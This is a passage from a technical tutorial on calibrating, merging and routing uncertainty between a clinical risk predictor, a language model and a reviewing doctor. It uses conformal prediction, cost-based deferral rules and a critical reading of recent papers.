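
A stricter threshold can raise or lower some error rates. The error rate among automatic decisions is one example, since a stricter threshold removes right decisions as well as wrong ones. Learn Then Test handles these cases by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit. If the limit is 10% and a setting fails on 4 of 100 calibration cases, the setting passes at the 5% level, because a true error rate of 10% would produce 4 or fewer failures only 2.4% of the time. With 5 failures, the probability is 5.8% and the setting does not pass. Testing many settings requires a stricter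 level for each.

### Sampling until the set contains an acceptable answer

Nobody can score every possible text, so conformal methods for free text have to work with the answers a language model produces. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set by sampling answers one at a time. The procedure drops an answer if its probability is too low or if it closely resembles one already in the set, and stops when the set's overall score is high enough. Each of these three rules has a threshold, and Learn Then Test finds combinations of thresholds for which the set contains at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate.

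If every sample had an independent 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would be enough for 90% coverage, since 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. Samples from one model are not independent, so the stopping rule needs calibration.

Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The average failure rate never exceeded the limit. On the trivia questions, their better stopping rules produced sets less than half the size of those from a rule based only on the number of samples.

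The study called an X-ray report acceptable if a separate model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report, so the guarantee covers only agreement on the labels that model extracts. Drawing more samples can't help when the language model makes the same mistake every time, as with the misread "A&O×1" earlier. If this happens on more prompts than the limit allows, no setting passes and the method returns no set.

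### Removing doubtful claims

A doctor may prefer one shorter summary to a set of several. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, score each one, and remove those below a calibrated threshold. They calibrate the threshold using the highest-scoring false claim in each labelled answer, because the threshold has to exceed that claim's score to leave only true claims.

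Suppose we take the highest-scoring false claim from each of nine labelled summaries, and the scores are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 means the summary had no false claim. For an 80% target, the threshold is again the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. If the pipeline removes every claim that scores 0.70 or less, including true ones, at least 80% of new summaries will contain no false claim.

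Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and scored each claim by how many of five further answers repeated it. For short biographies, removing around half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims raised that share by about 15 points. They labelled 50 answers per dataset and calibrated on half of them at a time, so the share varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

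An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful content remains when the model answers from reference documents. At strict targets, the method left many answers empty or uninformative. The guarantee failed when the calibration claims came from a different language model, most clearly in mathematics. It also failed when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but produced many more empty answers.

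They also found that a small entailment model, which checked claims against the reference text, matched or beat large language models at scoring the claims while using less than a hundredth of the computation. In the hospital, the notes could be the reference text.

Removing claims one by one can also leave a misleading text. If a summary keeps "new confusion overnight" but loses "confusion resolved by morning", every remaining claim is true, but the doctor gets the wrong impression. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model draws its answers instead of deleting claims.

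### Declining to answer

The simplest option is for the pipeline to either return the answer unchanged or abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) has the language model judge how similar its own sampled answers are, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" when they agree too little. Calibration sets the cut-off so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a limit. Compared with scores based on token probabilities, the method did about as well on short trivia answers and abstained less on a dataset with long answers.

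A limit on the rate of wrong answers can apply to all questions or only to those the model answers. A model that rarely answers can meet the first kind of limit even if most of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore gives separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. With the paper's method, answers were correct 75.0% of the time on average over six datasets, the highest of the methods compared. A hospital would need a much higher figure before using such answers without review.

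### Two guarantees do not add up to one

Suppose the predictor's sets contain the true outcome for 90% of patients, and the language model's sets contain the correct reading of the notes for 90%. Both are right for 80% of patients if their misses never overlap, and for 90% if they miss the same patients. Multiplying the two rates gives 81%, but, as with confidences, that is correct only if the misses are unrelated.

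If staff use only the final risk, the hospital can avoid the problem by treating the whole pipeline as one predictor, running it on labelled patients and calibrating the final output with the four steps. The hospital needs a joint guarantee when staff rely on both outputs, for example when a screen shows the risk and the finding from the notes that explains it.

One way to get a joint guarantee is to divide the allowed error rate between the components, which is called a Bonferroni correction. If two components each have 95% coverage, each misses at most 5% of patients, so at most 10% of patients are missed by one or both. The split can be uneven, such as 2% and 8%. The guarantee holds however the misses are related, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary when both components tend to miss the same patients.

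Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, calibrates the largest score across the components instead. For each labelled patient, the method keeps only the larger of the two scores, and split conformal prediction on these values gives one threshold q for both components. The proof takes two lines:

1. All of a patient's scores are at most q exactly when the largest is at most q.
2. The largest scores of the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, so the new one is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

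The nine patients show the difference. The predictor's scores are those from the first table.

| Predictor's score | Language model's score | Larger score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

For 80% joint coverage, splitting the error budget equally requires 90% coverage from each component, and the thresholds are the ninth smallest scores, 0.80 and 0.70. The alternative is to take the larger of each patient's two scores and use the eighth smallest of these, 0.60, as the threshold for both components. This narrows the range of risks for which the prediction set contains both outcomes from 0.20–0.80 to 0.40–0.60. The gain comes mostly from the last patient, who was hard for both components.

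A shared threshold can be looser than one component needs, as 0.60 is for the language model in the table, whose scores are mostly low. The problem gets worse if the scores have different scales. If one component's score is an entropy of up to 3 bits and the other's is between 0 and 1, the entropy will nearly always be larger, and the other component's sets may include everything. The hospital should first put both scores on a common scale, using data outside the calibration set.

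### What the PASC experiment measured

Kotte tested the method on a three-stage pipeline. The first stage finds names in news sentences, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it one of 18 types. Kotte used up to 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing.

| Target | Each stage calibrated alone | Split budget | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
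| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

The scores, as Kotte defines them for the experiment, do not use the true labels. This weakens the evidence for PASC from the 90% target, where it appeared to succeed clearly with the same average set size as the other two methods. The first stage's score is 1 minus the probability of the tag it predicted, and the second's is 1 minus the score of its top-ranked entry. If the pipeline confidently links "Paris" to the city when the sentence is about a person of that name, the score is close to 0 and the sentence counts as covered.

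With scores like these, the theorem guarantees only that the pipeline will be about as confident on new sentences as it was on the calibration sentences. It doesn't guarantee how often the pipeline will be right. The 96.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often the prediction sets contain the true label, even though the theorem is sound for scores based on true labels.

The numbers have other problems. Coverage at the 80% target was only 76.6%, and a tuned version of the split budget, with a target of 90%, reached 83.4%. The first stage's coverage at the 90% target was 86.0% on the actual split but 90.2% after Kotte pooled and reshuffled the sentences, so the calibration and test sentences probably came from different distributions. PASC's coverage was identical at the 95% and 90% targets, with no variation over five resamplings. Many tied scores would explain both this and how coverage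 could exceed the theorem's upper limit of 90.1%, which assumes no ties.

To use PASC, a hospital would need a true label for every stage. The outcome is in the record, but someone would have to read the notes to label the findings.

### An error budget that adds up

In a hand-over, only one component decides each case, so joint coverage is the wrong target. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this arrangement, CompCRC. Its cascade first sends each question to a cheap language model. It accepts the answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive model.

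CompCRC counts each stage's accepted errors as a share of *all* questions. Suppose a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong. Its error rate on the accepted questions is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's total risk. No question is accepted twice, so the stages' contributions add up exactly to that total, even if the stages' errors are related.

The method gives each stage a share of the total budget and then checks it on labelled questions that played no part in choosing the thresholds. A stage with m accepted errors among n questions passes if

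(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the stage's budget

The added 1 counts the next question as an error, in case it is one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the first model accepted 81 wrong answers out of 318 questions, which gives 82/319 = 25.7%, within the budget of 26.3%. The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes its check. Otherwise, a fallback chosen in advance replaces it, and the failed check shows which stage was responsible.

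Sun and colleagues tested three open models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, under a total budget of 45%. The table compares the cascade with the 9-billion-parameter model alone on 300 test questions from each dataset. Costs are relative to a simple routing rule.

| Questions | Cascade: accepted errors | Cascade: accuracy | Middle model: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
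| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 1.07 |

The cascade stayed within its 45% error budget everywhere, but that budget is very loose. The weakest model alone gets only 25.3% of the MMLU questions wrong, so accepting all its answers would have met the target. The smallest budgets that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper on all three datasets, so the cascade had no practical advantage over it in this test.

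CompCRC did somewhat better than a method that checks only the total risk. Its risk was 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower (four to six questions out of 300), and its cost on HellaSwag was 30% lower. However, checking each stage separately can reject a cascade whose total risk is acceptable. On GSM8K with a risk budget of 25%, the stages' risk figures added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third stage's figure was 3.12%, just over its budget of 3.07%.

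The guarantee doesn't cover answers that no stage accepted. If all three models are unsure, the cascade returns their most confident answer, and the method doesn't count it as an error even if it is wrong. This affected only 3 of the 900 test questions, but it could matter more with stricter thresholds.

### A predictor as the first stage

Sun and colleagues' proof does not require the stages to be language models. In the hospital's hand-over, the predictor would be the first stage and the language model the second, with a person taking the cases that neither decides. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the predictor decides 700 and gets 7 wrong, and the language model decides 200 and gets 14 wrong. The language model is wrong on 7% of the cases it decides, but across all 1,000 patients it adds only 1.4 percentage points to the two stages' combined error rate of 2.1%. The guarantee does not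 cover the person's errors.

Counting every error equally would be dangerous because, if 5% of patients deteriorate, a pipeline that always predicts they won't would meet an error budget slightly above 5%. The hospital can count only missed deteriorations, since the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.5% of all patients would then allow the automatic stages to miss one in ten of those who deteriorate.

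Checking such a small error budget requires many labelled patients. Suppose the predictor has a budget of 0.3% and the language model 0.2%, and the hospital checks each stage on its own set of 1,000 patients. The predictor passes if it misses at most two deteriorations, and the language model passes if it misses at most one. If their true error rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, both within budget, both stages would pass only about half the time. With 5,000 patients for each stage, both would pass about 89% of the time.

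## Turning combined uncertainty into a decision

For each patient, the hospital can call its urgent-care team, continue routine care or have a doctor review the case. The best choice depends on the merged risk and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Three actions and their costs

Suppose a false alarm costs 2, a missed deterioration costs 3 and a doctor's review costs 0.8, all in the same unit. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are:

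- Acting: 2 × (1 − p), because calling the team is a mistake only if the patient would not have deteriorated.
- Not acting: 3 × p.
- Review: 0.8, if the doctor always decides correctly.

Not acting has a lower expected loss than a review when 3p is below 0.8, so when the risk p is below 0.27. Acting has a lower expected loss than a review when 2(1 − p) is below 0.8, so when p is above 0.60. The doctor should review patients whose risk is between 0.27 and 0.60.

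For the patient with estimates of 0.30 and 0.40, the cheapest action depends on how the hospital merged them:

| Merging rule | Merged risk | Acting | Not acting | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying odds without the base rate | 0.22 | 1.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not acting |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.80 | Review |
| Bayesian odds updating | 0.72 | 0.56 | 2.16 | 0.80 | Acting |

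The merging rule alone can therefore decide whether a doctor looks at this patient.

In general, with costs F for a false alarm, M for a miss and R for a review, a review is cheapest when

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

The two automatic actions both cost 1.2 at p = F/(F + M), which is 0.4 here, so a review that costs more than 1.2 is never worthwhile. The lower risk limit for review depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If a missed deterioration cost 30 instead of 3, the doctor would have to see everyone with a risk between 2.7% and 60%.

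Expected costs are linear in the probability p, so only the average probability matters for an immediate decision. The hospital would take the same action if two models both gave a risk of 0.35 as it would if one gave 0.1 and the other 0.6, which average to 0.35. The disagreement matters only when the hospital can gather more information before deciding.

Letting a model decline uncertain cases is called selective prediction. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. If both mistakes cost 1, the cost rule has a single cut-off, 1 − R, and the pipeline asks a person when the confidence is below it. With unequal costs, each answer needs its own cut-off. In the example, the cut-off is 0.73 for "will not deteriorate" and 0.60 for "will deteriorate".

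Conformal prediction sets do not account for these costs. In the earlier nine-patient example, the ordinary sets contained both outcomes only for risks from 0.40 to 0.60. For a patient with a risk of 0.35, the set would contain only "will not deteriorate", so the patient would get no review, even though a review has the lowest expected cost.

When doctors cannot review everyone in the band, they should start with the patients for whom a review saves the most. A review saves 0.40 for a patient with a risk of 0.40 but only 0.20 for one with a risk of 0.50, even though the second patient's prediction looks more uncertain. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a harder version of this problem, in which the experts have a backlog and the system has to learn the language model's accuracy from delayed feedback on selected cases.

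### Routing from a cheap model to an expensive one

The hospital's hand-over from predictor to language model to doctor also saves money, because the language model runs only when the predictor is unsure.

Fanconi and van der Schaar built such a chain from a small language model, a larger one and a person. They minimise

risk = P(automatic answer is wrong) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(asking a person)

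where the two λ values set the price of computing and of human time. They used λ_a = 0.1, so one error cost as much as ten reviews. The most useful confidence signal was usually P(True) from the larger model, which checked the smaller model's answer. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing a new one.

With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the chain gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing on easy science questions than always using the larger model did, and 38% more on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions, the differences were 6% and −4%, with standard errors of 9 to 10 percentage points, so there was no clear benefit.

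Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, used two language models to extract details such as the camera and lens from search queries in a photo-management system. The small model, with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.847. The large model, with 12 billion, had an F1 of 0.932 at three times the cost. Kotte used isotonic regression to turn the small model's token probabilities into a probability of error, and sent a query to the large model when that probability was above a threshold. This cascade reached an F1 of 0.91 and cost 31% less than using the large model for every query. Three other routing rules with the same F1 cost 5% to 11% more than UCCI.

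The 31% saving is probably too high, because Kotte's cost formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, even though the small model has to answer first. The published costs imply that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries. Adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

Calibration makes a sensible threshold easier to choose, but any threshold on the calibrated score corresponds to one on the raw score. The advantage over routing by entropy therefore probably comes from using a better uncertainty score, although Kotte credits calibration for most of the benefit.

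### When the second model helps

In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 patents into technology categories. They used a low-compute text classifier trained on patents and passed its most uncertain cases to a fine-tuned language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Share of patents passed on | F1 on these patents, classifier | F1 on these patents, language model |
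|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.210 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 0.298 | 0.378 |
| 10% | 0.377 | 0.418 |
| 20% | 0.448 | 0.451 |

The language model helped on the hardest patents, but the benefit had almost vanished when 20% of patents were passed to it. Overall F1 hardly changed, at 0.614 with 5% of patents passed on and 0.616 for the classifier alone. F1 can rise on the hard patents and still fall slightly overall because the overall score pools all the labels. If the language model adds labels that are right a quarter of the time, they raise an F1 of 0.30 but lower one of 0.61.

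*When to Call an LLM* by Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) describes a design closer to the hospital's. An ensemble built mainly from decision trees recognised emotions in conversations and passed its least confident cases to GPT-4o-mini. The table gives F1 scores, with the cost per million utterances in brackets.

| Dataset | Ensemble | Language model | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (acted dialogue) | 0.595 ($10) | 0.536 ($170) | 0.620 ($82) |
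| MELD (television drama) | 0.561 ($10) | 0.631 ($99) | 0.643 ($61) |
| CMU-MOSI (video blogs) | 0.725 ($10) | 0.814 ($138) | 0.824 ($85) |

Routing did better than either model alone on all three datasets, although the gain on CMU-MOSI was too small to rule out chance. Udayagiri and colleagues chose the routing thresholds on the test data, which inflates the results. When they simulated choosing a threshold from 200 labelled utterances instead, F1 typically fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points, but routing still beat both models in 76% to 88% of the trials.

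The gain came from the two models making different errors. On MELD, the ensemble had an F1 of 0.03 for disgust and fear, which are rare in the data, while the language model had 0.53. On IEMOCAP, the ensemble did better late in long conversations and the language model did better near the start.

When Udayagiri and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a stronger classifier on IEMOCAP, routing cases to the language model raised F1 only from 0.618 to 0.630, which was not statistically significant. The stronger classifier may already have handled the cases where the language model used to help. The stronger classifier also needed a new threshold after each training run. On CMU-MOSI, the same threshold sent between 13% and 82% of cases to the language model, depending on the run.

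### Why low confidence is not enough

Routing by confidence can fail when the first model's confidence poorly predicts its errors. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. This beat passing on random decisions only when the fast model's confidence was informative. In the main held-out test, routing by confidence was 0.13 more accurate than random routing. It was 0.05 more accurate than the better of the two models alone, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.11.

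Even an informative confidence is not enough if the second model does no better on the same cases. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to escalate when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of the extra call, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Suppose c is 0.05. For a patient with no recent notes, the predictor and the language model might each be right with probability 0.60, so the call is wasted. For a patient with detailed notes, the probabilities might be 0.75 and 0.92, so the call is worthwhile. A rule that escalates whenever the predictor's confidence is below 0.70 gets both patients wrong.

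Confidence alone is sufficient if the second model is equally reliable on every case, or more generally if ranking cases by the first model's confidence also ranks them by how much the second model would help. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where this can fail, and tested each with image classifiers:

- The second model is a specialist. They trained one mainly on photographs of dogs, and the confidence rule sent it unclear photographs of other things.
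- Some labels are random. Both models do badly on these cases, so escalating them wastes computation.
- The data shift. The larger model coped better with classes that were rare in training, but the smaller model's confidence did not show which cases those were.

Their remedy is to train a small network to predict the difference in correctness between the two models from the first model's output. The training target comes from labelled cases that both models have answered, and is 1 if only the second is right, −1 if only the first is right and 0 otherwise. The pipeline escalates when the prediction exceeds c. This improved on the confidence rule in all three situations, but only slightly when the second model was a generalist with reliable probabilities. In one test the network overfitted because the second model's advantage was hard to predict. The hospital could add the length and age of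 the notes as inputs, since they probably affect how much the language model can contribute.

Learning to defer applies the same reasoning to people. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), it explicitly models the performance of whoever takes over, usually a human expert. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) explains that simple abstention is the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost.

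The 0.8 for a review assumed a perfect doctor. Suppose the doctor misses 10% of the patients who deteriorate and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. The cost of a review becomes

0.8 + 3 × 0.10 × p + 2 × 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.2p

and the band for review shrinks from 0.27–0.60 to 0.32–0.50. The patient at 0.35 still goes to the doctor, but one at 0.55 no longer does.

### Different causes call for different actions

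Two patients can both have a merged risk of 0.40 for different reasons. One patient's last blood test may be twelve hours old, while the other's notes may contradict each other. A doctor could review both cases, but a new blood test for the first patient or a question to the nurse about the second might resolve the uncertainty with less effort. The merged number does not show which action would help, so the pipeline should keep the separate signals as well.

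| What the pipeline finds | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate is missing or old | Poor input | Repeat the test |
| Sampled answers split between two readings of a note | Ambiguous wording | Ask the nurse who wrote it |
| Sampled answers differ on what an abbreviation means | Missing knowledge | Search the hospital's list of abbreviations, or ask a specialist |
| The patient is far from all training patients | Unfamiliar case | Send to a doctor |
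| Both components are confident but disagree | One has missed something | Send to a doctor with both explanations |

The pipeline should trigger the question to the nurse itself, because language models rarely ask for clarification.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot-driving system in which a model receives a camera image and a task, such as turning right at a stop sign, and writes a plan. The system calculates a perception score for whether the model has identified the objects in the image and a planning score for whether the plan obeys ten safety rules. The robot takes another image if the perception score is below 0.7, and does not carry out the plan if the planning score is below 0.7.

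In 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94 but the planning score only from 0.28 to 0.31. Because better images could not fix the model's poor planning, Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on plans that obeyed the rules, leaving out images with low perception scores. The planning score rose to 0.96, compared with 0.93 when they fine-tuned without this filter.

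Four of the 50 plans from the fine-tuned model broke a rule. All four had planning scores below 0.7, so rejecting plans below that threshold reduced violations from 8% to zero. This is encouraging but imprecise, because with at most 46 plans left, the true violation rate could still be about 6%. The scores also have a weaker guarantee than the paper suggests. They come from conformal calibration, whose standard guarantee requires an error rate fixed in advance, but the method chooses a different rate for each image based on that image.

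### What more information is worth

The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the new result. Suppose a new blood test is abnormal for 70% of patients who deteriorate and 20% of those who do not.

For the patient at 0.35, an abnormal result raises the risk to 0.65, and acting becomes cheapest. A normal result lowers it to 0.17, and not acting becomes cheapest. The remaining costs come from false alarms after abnormal results and misses after normal ones:

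2 × (0.65 × 0.20) + 3 × (0.35 × 0.30) = 0.26 + 0.315 = 0.575

Without the test, the lowest-cost action was a review, at a cost of 0.80, so the test is worth 0.225 for the patient with a risk of 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.096 for a patient with a risk of 0.72. The test is worth nothing for a patient with a risk of 0.05, because even an abnormal result raises the risk only to 0.16 and the patient stays on routine care. If the test costs 0.15, the hospital should order it only for the patient with a risk of 0.35.

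### Should the controlling layer be Bayesian?

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, May 2026) argues that systems built from language models and other tools should make all such decisions this way. The language models need not be Bayesian themselves, because a separate controller keeps an explicit probability for whatever the decision depends on, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, and treats each component's output as evidence about it. The controller chooses the action with the best expected result, and calls another component only if the information is worth more than the call.

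After output z from a component, the controller updates its belief about outcome y:

new belief ∝ old belief × [q(y | z) / p₀(y)]^α

Here q is the recalibrated probability given that output, p₀ is the base rate and α is a weight for the component's reliability. For the hospital's two components, this is the weighted log-odds formula used for merging.

Anyone who takes this position must therefore still choose the weights. Papamarkou and colleagues give the option of dividing a maximum total weight among the components according to their past log scores, so two equally accurate components would get half each. With a total of 1, the merged risk is 0.35 and the patient goes to a doctor, but with a total of 2, it is 0.72 and the pipeline calls the team. Past accuracy does not show how much the components' evidence overlaps. Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend tuning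 the weights on held-out tasks and pooling related evidence cautiously.

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss several objections:

- *Simpler methods already work.* They concede that there is little evidence that systems run by prompts and fixed workflows suffer from lacking explicit probabilities. Their reply is that the need grows as tasks become longer, mistakes more expensive and tools more numerous.
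- *Other decision methods need no explicit beliefs.* Reinforcement learning, for example, can learn good actions directly from rewards. They answer that explicit beliefs make it easier to weigh the cost of more information and decide when to ask a person.
- *Turning free text into evidence only moves the problem.* Someone still has to work out how much a given answer should change the belief. They propose learning this from past cases with known outcomes, and giving less weight to doubtful sources.
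- *Calculating the value of information is too slow.* An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of future calls. They suggest looking one step ahead or training a model to estimate the benefit.

The paper offers examples and design patterns but no experiments. Its argument is stronger for the hospital than for many other systems, because the hospital records whether each patient deteriorated, has only a few possible actions and can calculate one step ahead almost instantly. A system that gives policy advice has no such record to learn from, and the objection about turning text into evidence is harder to answer there.

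### The doctor who reviews the case

A reviewer's accuracy can change during a shift. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral methods assume accuracy is fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases affect it. Their method predicts such changes from the expert's recent results. It outperformed earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection.

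If the doctor's miss rate rises from 10% to 25% late in a night shift, the expected loss from a review becomes 0.9 + 0.65p, and the range of risks where review has the lowest expected loss shrinks to 0.38–0.42. The patient at 0.35 would then stay on routine care. Since the patient's risk has not changed, the hospital has a reason to bring in a rested colleague.

The information on the screen may also affect the doctor's accuracy. With a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction set containing both answers gives the doctor no information beyond the pipeline's request for a review. A set of possible causes would be more informative. A displayed risk of 0.35 could help the doctor weigh the evidence, or the doctor could anchor on it and review the case less independently.

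The hospital can measure the effect by showing the display in a random half of reviews and comparing the doctors' misses and false alarms with and without it. It would need about 430 patients who deteriorate in each half to reliably detect a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 5%. At a risk of 0.40, that improvement would save 0.06 per review. If the cost of a review is proportional to its length, a display that made reviews more than 7.5% longer would cost more than it saved.

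## Testing the assembled pipeline and keeping it calibrated

The cost thresholds work only if the merged risk estimate is accurate for the patients the hospital now treats. Testing the components separately cannot establish this, because their evidence may overlap. The hospital therefore has to test the pipeline's final decisions before launch and, because calibration can drift, at intervals afterwards.

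### The test in order

1. Define the outcome and the score. Here the outcome is deterioration within 24 hours, and the score is the average cost per patient, with 2 for a false alarm, 3 for a miss and 0.8 for a review.
2. Collect patients whose records contain the predictor's risk, the language model's answer and the outcome. Both components may use only what staff had recorded by the time of the prediction.
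3. Split the patients by person and by time. All of one person's admissions go into the same part, and the most recent months form the test set.
4. Fit the recalibration functions, merging weights and thresholds on the earlier patients, then freeze them.
5. Run the whole pipeline on the test set once. Record the average cost, the misses, the false alarms, the auto-decision rate and the calibration of the merged risk.
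6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the predictor alone, the language model alone and the plain average of their risks.

Published tests often leave out some of this. *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) combined both kinds of model on 1,190 records but lists the lack of any calibration or cost analysis among its limitations. Cho and colleagues fitted their recalibration on the validation set and reported the recalibrated Brier scores on the same set, so those scores are probably a little too good.

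Every system must also be tested on the same patients. When Cho and colleagues masked words that hint at discharge in the notes, the best Brier score fell from 0.09 to 0.02. But judging by their figures, discharges made up about 22% of cases before the masking and 4% after it. That change alone would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.04 for a forecast that always gives the overall discharge rate. Three of the four models trained on the masked notes identified no discharges.

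The hospital can put an interval around a difference in cost by drawing patients at random with replacement, recomputing the difference, and repeating this a few thousand times. It should keep all of a patient's decisions together in each draw, because decisions about the same person are related. It should also refit everything in each round. In tests by Lin and colleagues, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for fitted methods.

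### When both components fail together

Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients, and each component gives a yes-or-no answer. The numbers in brackets are what unrelated errors would produce.

| | Language model right | Language model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 820 (792) | 80 (108) | 900 |
| Predictor wrong | 60 (88) | 40 (12) | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Both components are wrong on 40 patients, more than three times the 12 expected from their error rates if the errors were independent. If the pipeline decides automatically whenever the components agree, it decides 860 cases and gets 4.7% of them wrong. With independent errors, it would get 1.5% wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the components always agree when both are wrong, so checking for agreement can't catch these errors.

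Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a rule that picks one of the components' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. The table shows that such a rule could be right at most 96% of the time here, six points more than the predictor alone. Merging probabilities can exceed this limit because it can produce an answer that no component gave. For example, risks of 0.30 and 0.40 both mean "will not deteriorate" at a cut-off of 0.5, but Bayesian updating combined them into 0.72, which means "will deteriorate".

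With three or more components, the hospital has to count joint failures directly, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often they occur. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all the language models would fail together on 2.3%.

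Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on a question from one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

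A trained predictor may fail on different cases than a language model does. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) took a majority vote of trained text classifiers and GPT models on radiology reports, and F1 rose by more than 0.10 for the findings that needed follow-up. The hospital's predictor and language model also have different inputs, which should help, but only the table can show how much.

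### How many patients the test needs

If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One error raises the number of cases needed to show an error rate below 5% from 59 to 93, and two errors raise it to 124.

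For misses, n counts only the patients who deteriorate. At a 5% event rate, a test set needs about 1,180 patients to include 59 who deteriorate. If the hospital wants the same assurance for a ward that treats a tenth of the hospital's patients, it needs about 11,800 overall. The test set therefore has to be large enough to include enough cases of the rarest outcome in the smallest group that matters.

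Checking calibration takes more cases than counting errors. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model, each from 100 patients, and the curves still varied widely. *External validation of the parental attitude about childhood vaccination scale* cites a common rule of thumb that a flexible calibration curve needs at least 200 events and 200 non-events. At a 5% event rate, that means 4,000 patients.

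Estimating the calibration slope precisely takes even more data. The slope shows whether predictions are too extreme, and it comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds. A value of 1 is correct, and a value below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* calculated that estimating the slope to within 0.1 required about 8,000 people and 400 events.

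### Calibration at each step of a long case

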